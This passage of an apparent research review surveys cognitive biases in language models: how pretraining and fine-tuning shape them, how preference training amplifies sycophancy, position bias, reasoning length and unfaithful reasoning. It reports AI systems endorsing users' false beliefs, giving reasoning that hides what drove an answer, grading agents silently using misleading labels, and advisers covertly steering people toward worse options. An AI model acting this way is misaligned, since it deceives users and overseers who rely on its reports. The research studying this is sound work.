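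| Decoy beside the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy beside the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

Most bias scores rose after fine-tuning, many from near zero. But a model that can't do the task can also score near zero. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option nearly every time, so the products hardly affected its answers. On the logic problems, the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate. The researchers also used different scoring methods. They read the fine-tuned models' written answers but compared the probabilities of fixed answers for the pretrained models.

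One result suggests that some of the bias existed before fine-tuning. When the prompt included a few unrelated examples to show the answer format, the pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its fine-tuned version, with no change to the model itself. However, the other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen biases. Kraishan cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the same models estimated people's opinions. The fine-tuned versions varied much less from answer to answer but had larger systematic error.

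### Swapping the instruction data

Fine-tuning could teach a model a new bias or bring out one already present from pretraining. To distinguish between these possibilities, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*).

The researchers chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their developers had published the training data and the usual fine-tuning had shifted some of the models' biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, T5's belief score had risen to 0.50, while OLMo's had fallen to −0.32. OLMo's instruction data, Tulu-2, consist of conversations between users and assistants. T5's instruction data, Flan, cover more than a thousand language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer.

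Two pretrained models and two sets of instruction data make four combinations, known as a 2×2 design. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each model's bias vector is the list of its 32 scores:

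v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

If instruction data cause the biases, models with the same instruction data should have similar vectors. If pretraining causes them, a model's vector should stay similar when its instruction data change. The averages over three seeds show examples of both patterns.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
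| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, belief bias and anchoring varied with the pretrained model, while loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the instruction data. Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were too close to zero in all four combinations of model and data to reveal their origin.

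To compare whole vectors, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models first by pretraining and then by instruction data, and calculated how well each grouping fitted. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. The average was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. This means that models with different pretraining were about 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining, while the difference for instruction data was only about 4%.

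Only the grouping by pretraining did significantly better than shuffled labels. But when the researchers compared 6,000 scores per model, mostly one for each scenario, instead of 32, both groupings did significantly better, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Pretraining thus had the larger effect, but the effect of instruction data was also detectable. Even 0.104 is a low silhouette score, so models with the same pretraining still differed considerably.

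Some of that variation was chance. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group) under the three seeds, so anyone who tested only the third model would have reported a strong bias.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't fully separate its effect from that of pretraining text. OLMo uses causal masking, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, while the part of T5 that reads the prompt lets each token draw on those before and after it. A replication on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B reduces this problem because their designs are much more alike. It used six models that other teams had fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or a set of conversations called ShareGPT. Grouping by pretraining again fitted better, at 0.096 against 0.014. Six models are too few for a firm result, though, because there are only ten ways to split them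 into two groups of three, so even the best possible split would come up by chance one time in ten.

The main experiment also only approximated the original fine-tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models recovered at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's gain on a general knowledge test, but their biases matched the originals less well, with correlations across the biases of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For status quo bias, the original T5 scored 0.86, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19. Weaker fine-tuning might leave more of the pretrained pattern in place, which would favour the paper's conclusion. All the models are also small and several years old.

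The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. *Instructed to Bias* measured how much bias fine-tuning added to a model, while the cross-tuning experiment measured whether different instruction data led to different biases. Fine-tuning can make a bias much stronger even if the pretrained model determines its direction. Mistral's jump after a few examples fits this account, as does the shift in OLMo's belief score for valid arguments away from the human direction after fine-tuning. But Itzhak and colleagues assumed rather than measured the hidden tendency in their causal diagram, and the instruction data seem to have set the direction of loss aversion.

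### Which texts cause the bias

Cross-tuning doesn't identify which texts are responsible for a bias. Pretraining text could contain people's errors, which the model may copy. It could also mislead a model even if every sentence is accurate, because people write about unusual events more than ordinary ones, which skews the overall picture. An agent trained on thousands of reports of database failures and few of expired certificates may overestimate how often databases fail. Similarly, a model may prefer an API that its training text covers much more than the alternatives.

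*Instructed to Bias* cites a measured example of skewed coverage in training data. Shwartz and Choi showed in 2020 that pretrained models gave infrequent actions priority over more common ones. Coverage can be skewed even if the texts contain no mistakes.

The best-measured evidence that models copy biases from their training data concerns social stereotypes rather than errors in decisions. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining and then changed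 little, even during fine-tuning.

For each pair, they also measured how strongly the words went together in the pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))]

The association score is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Before training, the models' preferences had no relation to these associations. From step 2,000 onwards, the models favoured stereotypes more when the words involved were more strongly associated in the text. The relation held after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. It is still a correlation, and counting shared appearances doesn't distinguish writers who endorse a stereotype from those who quote it to reject it.

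Changing the mix of sources had less predictable effects. When developers left Reddit out of one corpus, gender scores moved closer to neutral on two tests, but race scores rose on one and fell on the other. In another set of models, the one trained on a mixture of two corpora was more stereotyped (63.5%) than those trained on either corpus alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Removing a source changes what the corpus covers and also removes whatever errors the source's writers made, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two changes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment tracing anchoring or the sunk-cost effect to particular texts.

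Yahia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning left the internal basis of the stereotypes largely intact. They weakened a model's preference by disrupting its representation of the group in the sentence, then put back parts of the network's original activity. In the fine-tuned model, activity copied from the pretrained version restored the preference about as well as the fine-tuned model's own activity did. This supports the idea that the pattern forms during pretraining, although the models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

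### Rewarding agreement

The cross-tuning experiment dealt with instruction data, but many assistants also go through preference training. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

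Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user's belief was false, since a user's opinion is often good evidence. In the idealised form of preference training they analysed, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

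Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, the reward model scores endorsement one point above correction, and β = 1. Endorsing answers are then multiplied by about 2.72 relative to corrections, and their share becomes

0.3 × 2.72/(0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%

If correction scores one point higher instead, the share falls to about 14%. A model that starts at 1% rises only to about 3% under the same push towards agreement, so the damage is smallest where the model already almost always corrects the user. (These figures are invented.)

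Whether a reward model scores agreement above correction on average depends on how strongly raters favour agreement as well as how often. The difference in reward between two answers typically corresponds to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average reward is still higher for correction.

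Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest.

The researchers next had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. After training with the reward, the model also agreed with false beliefs more often overall than before. An outage agent with the same tendency would be too ready to confirm an engineer's mistaken theory about the payment service.

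Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would bring the share back to 30%. They proved that the right penalty stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would need to recognise both false beliefs and subtle forms of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

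Reward models can also favour answers because of their position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested. Most favoured the first answer choice over the last, and one strongly favoured the last.

### Why early text can have more influence

Order effects can arise even without such training. The model learns by predicting the text that comes next, so in every layer causal masking limits each position's attention to itself and earlier positions.

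If a model reads four items, one per position, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, then after one layer the last position, which produces the answer, has drawn 25% of its information from each item. In the second layer, it draws on positions that already contain information from earlier items, so the shares become 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first to last.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the general formula for a long text. If x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the influence of position x after H layers is

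ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1)/(H − 1)!

This value is 1 everywhere in a model with one layer, but with two or more layers it grows without limit towards the start of the text. The bias towards early text therefore exists before training.

Causal masking favours early text, but an agent doesn't always favour the first item, because other parts of the network work against this bias. Residual connections carry each position's own content forward alongside what attention collects, and positional encodings mark each token's position, often in a way that favours nearby text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that such encodings partly offset the advantage of early text, and that training data also affect the result. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined masking, residual connections and encodings in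 one theory of influence. It often predicts a U shape, in which the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than those of simpler versions.

### Are these biases unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) go further in *Bias by Necessity*, claiming that causal masking makes primacy (the advantage of early items) and anchoring mathematically inevitable. They assume that a model gives some attention to earlier tokens, uses causal masking, and produces output that depends on both the content and the position of tokens. Ordinary LLMs meet these conditions. Wu and colleagues note that models with limited attention windows or other architectures, such as Mamba, may behave differently.

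The primacy theorem proves less than its name suggests. It states only that, for some input, changing the order changes the probability of some output. That change could be tiny, and a model that always favoured the last item would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that position affects the output, which is close to its conclusion. Any useful language model must meet that assumption, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things.

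The proof rests on a claim that total attention received always falls from one position to the next, and this doesn't follow from the assumptions. Comparing an earlier position j with a later position k, the difference in one layer is

(attention to j from positions before k) + (attention to j − attention to k, from position k onwards)

Wu and colleagues drop the second bracket, which is safe only if later tokens give j at least as much attention as they give k, or only negligibly less. If the second of three tokens attends only to the first, and the third only to itself, the three tokens receive totals of 2, 0 and 1, so the second receives less attention than the third. The first token receives more than the last in any ordinary network, because the first can attend only to itself while the last divides its attention. But attention received is not the same as influence on the answer, as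 the single-layer example shows.

Under the anchoring theorem, the answer must carry a minimum amount of information about an earlier number. The proof shows that attention passes the number into the network's internal state, but later layers could discard it. Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum at 3.2 nats, a unit of information, for a typical model. An experiment with one high and one low anchor can't produce that much, because learning which of two equally likely anchors appeared provides only 0.69 nats. The theorem also doesn't show that answers move towards the anchor, since answers that move away from it can carry just as much information about it.

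Their last theorem concerns how many runs it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, but a random sample can approximate the average. By their formula, 2,500 orders bring the typical error down to 0.01 in the worst case. The theorem covers only this method. An agent choosing among ten tools could instead score each tool in a separate prompt, which takes ten runs and avoids order effects but prevents direct comparison. Averaging also has a drawback, which appears in tests cited by *Bits or permutations?* (2026). Averaging each order with its reverse made answers more consistent, partly because the models settled on the same wrong option.

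Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Each model answered 200 estimation questions that came with eight sentences of background, one of which contained a misleading number. Anchoring was stronger when the number came earlier, and an exponential decay curve explained 89% of the variation. Anchoring rates ranged from 38% to 51% in the six models for which they were published. These results are evidence of a primacy effect in those models, but they can't show that masking caused it, because all the models had also learned from human text.

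A companion experiment on people supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. Wu and colleagues predicted an effect between 0.35 and 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52, but the group averages and spreads they give imply about 0.79, which is outside the predicted range.

Results from more recent models are the best reason to doubt that order effects must be large. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost none, although they also generate text from left to right.

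### Correcting a model from the inside

Removing a bias by further training is difficult because the right training examples are often unclear. *Instructed to Bias* notes that training on its belief-bias problems might improve logic but damage common sense, and that the choices in the decoy and certainty tests have no correct answers to train on. However, training has reduced confirmation bias in a narrower setting, where agents search for evidence.

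Another approach is to edit the model's internal state while it runs, as VALIGN does to reduce framing effects. Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one encouraging it to trust a mental shortcut and the other warning it not to. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then subtracted a multiple of that direction from the activity at one layer during a task.

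A simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of prompt with about 98% accuracy, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the network represents the biases. An earlier version of the test detected only whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction. The new prompts fix that problem, but their wording still differs ("reliable" in one, "do not reliably" in the other), so the classifier may be recognising the advice rather than a bias.

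Huang and colleagues reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% with the best of 93 combinations of layer and strength. They used 100 test items for each family of biases, and choosing the best of so many combinations on so few items can exaggerate the reduction. Llama's score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's score fell by 19 points when the researchers corrected judgment biases such as anchoring, and by about 11 when they corrected biases from the way information is presented.

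The learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more than random ones. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the network in general, which can stop a model from giving the biased answer without helping it find a better one. Qwen's loss of ability is consistent with this explanation. Instructions in the prompt lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for judgment biases, but they greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option.

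An answer's position may be easier to isolate inside a network than a bias of judgment. *One Bias After Another* removed reward models' internal signals for answer position, which reduced position bias in many of the models but did not eliminate it.

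## Reasoning before the answer

Editing a model's internal state requires access to the neural network, but anyone who builds an agent can let the model write more before it answers. Many current LLMs are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out their reasoning, in reasoning tokens, before answering. Builders can usually request a limit on the number of these tokens. If more reasoning weakened biases, raising the limit would improve the model's judgment.

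The idea that reasoning before answering might reduce bias comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, associative judgment from slow, deliberate reasoning. In these theories, biases such as anchoring come from fast judgment, and deliberation can override them. Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication task is consistent with this, since both groups could have worked out the right answer with time and paper.

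Many of the results so far come from models that had little or no chance to reason before answering. Wang and Zhang's models could reply only with a letter, and the GPT models in the experiments on pre-filled values ran with their reasoning switched off. If a model's reasoning works like human deliberation, models should show less bias when they reason first, and even less when they reason for longer. Most tests of this prediction use single decisions, so they don't show what longer reasoning does when an agent has to discover a rule or resist a nudge on a web page.

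### A test that counted the tokens

Kraishan tested both parts of the prediction with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 each had a reasoning model and a counterpart that answers directly. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and repeated every prompt ten times at each setting, which took 12,350 calls.

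A requested limit doesn't determine how much a model reasons, so Kraishan also recorded how many tokens each call used. The table gives the averages.

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the ceiling on reasoning and used far less than the higher ceilings allowed. For GPT-5.1, the service relaying the requests converted the ceiling to an effort level, and all three positive ceilings produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even at a ceiling of zero, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls exceeded the 1,024 ceiling. Kraishan therefore dropped the zero ceiling for those two models and used sibling models as the comparison.

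The reasoning models were not less biased. Kraishan compared the size of the bias scores, ignoring their sign, and the reasoning model's average was slightly higher in all four families. The overall difference was +0.031 (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157), which could easily be chance. The direct-answer scores that Kraishan reports for three of the families average between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the lower end of the interval would mean a reduction of only about 4%.

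Bias also did not reliably fall as reasoning got longer. For Claude, each doubling of reasoning tokens changed the size of the bias score by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's scores rose in one of two analyses, but its reasoning was effectively either off or on, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of length.

The second finding is weaker than the first because the amount of reasoning varied little. The ceiling controlled only Claude's reasoning, and Claude averaged at most about 800 tokens on any item. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 varied more, up to about 3,400 tokens, but the experimenter did not control most of that variation. An agent working on a hard outage may reason for far longer.

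The scores may also count some rational answers as biased. Loss aversion had by far the largest average score of the six biases, about 44% of the sum of their absolute scores, and it ran against the human direction. Kraishan suggests that someone who maximises expected value would answer these items the same way. But if a rational person would change their answer between the control and treatment prompts, the prompts differ in a relevant way and the change isn't an error. A model that calculated more carefully would then get a higher bias score, which could account for part of the missing benefit from reasoning.

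### Biases that run the other way

The direction of the scores was a bigger surprise than their size. Positive scores run in the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
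| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

In all seven models, anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, while framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were reversed. For example, if people rate a plan more highly after reading its success rate than after reading its failure rate, a model with a reversed framing effect would rate the same plan more highly after reading the failure rate.

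Of the reversals, only framing passes a test that treats the five items as the independent observations. The intervals for confirmation and escalation also exclude zero, but intervals from resampling just five items tend to be too narrow. All seven models answered the same five items per bias, so an oddity in those items would show up in every model. This weakens Kraishan's argument that chance in the choice of items wouldn't give all seven models the same sign. The benchmark's coding specifies for each item which way people lean and whether the answer scale runs backwards, and a mistake there would also affect every model. There is no evidence of such a mistake, but agreement between models can't rule it out.

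If the reversal is real, it counts against the simplest explanation of these biases, which is that models copy human errors from the text they are trained on. Copying would produce human-like shifts of varying strength, not a consistent shift in the opposite direction. This explanation fits the anchoring results but not the framing reversal. Older models did show human-like framing on items from the same benchmark, with OLMo scoring about +0.5 in the cross-tuning experiment.

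Kraishan tentatively suggests that preference training has pushed newer models past neutrality. If so, the sensitivity to framing could still come from human text, with later training determining its direction. OLMo's belief-bias scores fell below zero after fine-tuning, so training can push a model past neutrality. But the data don't establish that this happened in the models Kraishan tested, because the study differs from earlier ones in its scoring and items as well as in the age of its models.

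An audit that checks only for the human pattern would pass an agent whose framing effect is reversed, even though the wording still changes its answers.

### Where reasoning seems to help

Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size. They scored resistance as 1 minus the share of biased answers. The table compares ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with DeepSeek's reasoning versions from the same families.

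| Family and size | Framing | Anchoring | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.358 → 0.686 | 0.580 → 0.613 | 0.951 → 0.702 |
| Llama 8B | 0.415 → 0.705 | 0.542 → 0.551 | 0.919 → 0.783 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.365 → 0.826 | 0.703 → 0.690 | 0.995 → 0.974 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.602 → 0.865 | 0.723 → 0.728 | 0.922 → 0.963 |
| Llama 70B | 0.697 → 0.717 | 0.650 → 0.624 | 0.983 → 0.983 |

Framing bias fell substantially in every model except the 70B one, while anchoring hardly changed. Confirmation bias got considerably worse in the two smallest models. The models in each pair differ in their further training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

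An example from the study suggests why framing might differ from other biases. One surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The biased answer is to choose the second, but subtraction shows that the first succeeds 89% of the time. Writing out the reasoning helps with a problem like this because a calculation can solve it, whereas many of Kraishan's items require a judgment that no calculation can settle.

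The two results may not conflict. Knipper and colleagues count only answers that lean in the same direction as people's, so a model with a reversed framing effect would look resistant to framing. In the surgeon example, a model that always preferred the option described by its failures would get the right answer every time.

Results on position bias are similarly divided. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* includes a test in which the model answers a question from several documents. The accuracy of reasoning models depended less on the relevant document's position, and the paper recommends explicit reasoning as a general remedy.

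Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The main tests required an answer of a single token. If u is the logit for an option and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, the odds of choosing A over B follow from

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/τ

When A and B are the same investment, the right-hand side should be zero. Any other value reflects a preference for a position or its label. With logits of 2 for A and 1 for B and a temperature of 1, for example, a model would choose A 73% of the time. The same advantage matters less when one option is clearly better. If B's merits gave it a lead of three units and A gained one unit from its position, the model would still choose B 88% of the time. This is why Buchanan and Foster saw choices change mainly when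 the options were nearly equal.

They also measured position bias after letting four small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, write out their reasoning. The bias grew in three of them, and in Qwen 3 it both switched direction and grew. This is possibly because each sentence the model writes becomes part of its context, so it can build arguments for a slight early preference before making its choice. When a model searches documents for a fact, its reasoning has something to check, but when it chooses between two equally good investments, the extra text may only elaborate on its first inclination.

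In two studies, longer reasoning was associated with more biased or incorrect answers. In the Qwen3 models studied in *BiasTrace* (2026), reasoning that the researchers labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, against 378 for the rest. The odds of a biased output were about 2.5 times as high after overthinking, even after adjusting for length, and longer reasoning also predicted bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found weak negative correlations, from −0.15 to −0.23, between reasoning length and correct answers on tests of social bias. Difficult questions could explain both patterns, since they may lead a model to write more and make more mistakes.

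### Restating the anchor

Kraishan tried a simpler remedy on the anchoring items, adding one line that instructed the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items and in five of the seven models, by 0.015 on average (p = .057).

That effect is small. On the marketing task, an anchoring score of 0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points of the budget, and restating the numbers would remove 1.5 of those points. The experiment was also too small to show whether the effect is real. With five items, a test that counts only how many improved can't give a p-value below 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .063, even if all five improve.

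Kraishan contrasts this with extra reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring at all. The contrast is suggestive, but the restating result just missed significance, and Kraishan did not test the difference between the two. The stronger argument for restating is that it takes only one line of prompt, so a builder who expects stray numbers in an agent's context can test it in an afternoon. An instruction to restate something else would be a useful comparison, because the improvement might come from any step that goes back over the prompt's details.

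Other changes to the prompt have had effects of similar size on anchoring. When Knipper and colleagues added basic context and restated the task clearly, average resistance to anchoring rose from 0.611 to 0.649. Resistance to framing averaged 0.538 for prompts that also described a good answer, with words such as "objective" and "fair", compared with 0.473 for the barest prompts. Hwang and colleagues found that an instruction to judge objectively made choices less stable, but the results may differ because they counted changes in either direction, while Knipper and colleagues counted only answers that leaned towards the typical human bias.

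### What the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that fails to remove a bias might still let a reader see how the anchor affected the answer. This requires the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what influenced the answer.

Nothing in the way a model works guarantees that its written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The reasoning is itself generated text, so an irrelevant number in the prompt can shape it, and attention also carries that number directly to the position where the answer appears. The model keeps no separate record of which words changed its probabilities or by how much. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't reward a faithful account of how the model reached them, and it can make the account less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while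 the accuracy of the answers held steady.

Researchers knew before reasoning models existed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In early experiments described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), adding text that suggested an answer shifted the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned the suggestion. Later studies plant a hint and measure how often the reasoning acknowledges it when it influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study this rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and that unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on how developers had trained the models than on their size.

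Newer models often ignore planted hints, which makes this test less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for influences that come from a model's own values. In one task, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a given threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second prompt reverses the rule. The number of spots doesn't depend on the bet, so a consistent gap between the answers to the two prompts is a bias.

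Most of the models showed some gap. In one published run, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate under 40 million. Its reasoning, which Betley and colleagues saw in summary, first dismissed the bet as an attempt at manipulation. The model then estimated 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, describing the third as its honest answer regardless of how the user had framed the question. It stopped at 36 million. Each revision looks like an ordinary reconsideration, first of the number of giraffes and then of the number of spots on each. The bias is in when the model stopped revising, which no single sentence of the reasoning shows. Qwen3.6, by contrast, wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

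This example also counts against the dual-process prediction. A model that had to answer at once could not have kept revising until the total fit its bias. Here the bias seems to have reached the answer through the extra reasoning.

Betley and colleagues also gave coding agents a spreadsheet of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to different models. Every agent tested gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models, and the agents mostly gave the user no sign that they had used the labels. The agents had the answers in front of them, so they had less reason to use the labels than a grader with no time to read the work. An instruction to grade fairly removed the effect in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex.

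Many of these biases were small, and the giraffe bet is artificial. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the companies. They do show that a recent model can repeatedly write that it is impartial while its answers change with the stakes. Finding such a bias requires changing the feature suspected of causing it and rerunning the task, because the reasoning alone can look sound.

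### Whether a human reader notices

In practice, a person often reads the agent's case and makes the final decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how well that works in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

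In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options: how to measure productivity, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

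The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option's chance of being chosen was therefore 72 percentage points higher when the coin favoured it (86% rather than 14%). When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

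Much of this influence came from the agent speaking first. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But among analysts who had already chosen a side, 60% still switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

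The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). The agent's leanings still influenced the result indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, they correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Not all of this is necessarily an error, since it is reasonable to go along with a competent colleague when two options are equally defensible. The agent was useful in other ways. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 6% with the agent and 55% without it. The trial also covered one task with artificial data, in a field new to the analysts, and its agent was instructed to take sides. But the analysts' conclusions become less independent. Even without instructions to take sides, the agent picked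 the same five options in 91% of runs, so many analysts using it could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Failure is clearer in an experiment where one option really was better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden goal of promoting inferior options to 233 people. In the financial scenarios, preferences for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful.

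One reason may be that people argue less with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI objected less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

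People don't always adopt a chatbot's slant, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against their view on an economic policy. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. These participants already had a view on the policy and heard the arguments only when the subject came up. Most of the analysts heard the agent's side before forming a view, on a question they had to settle within the hour.

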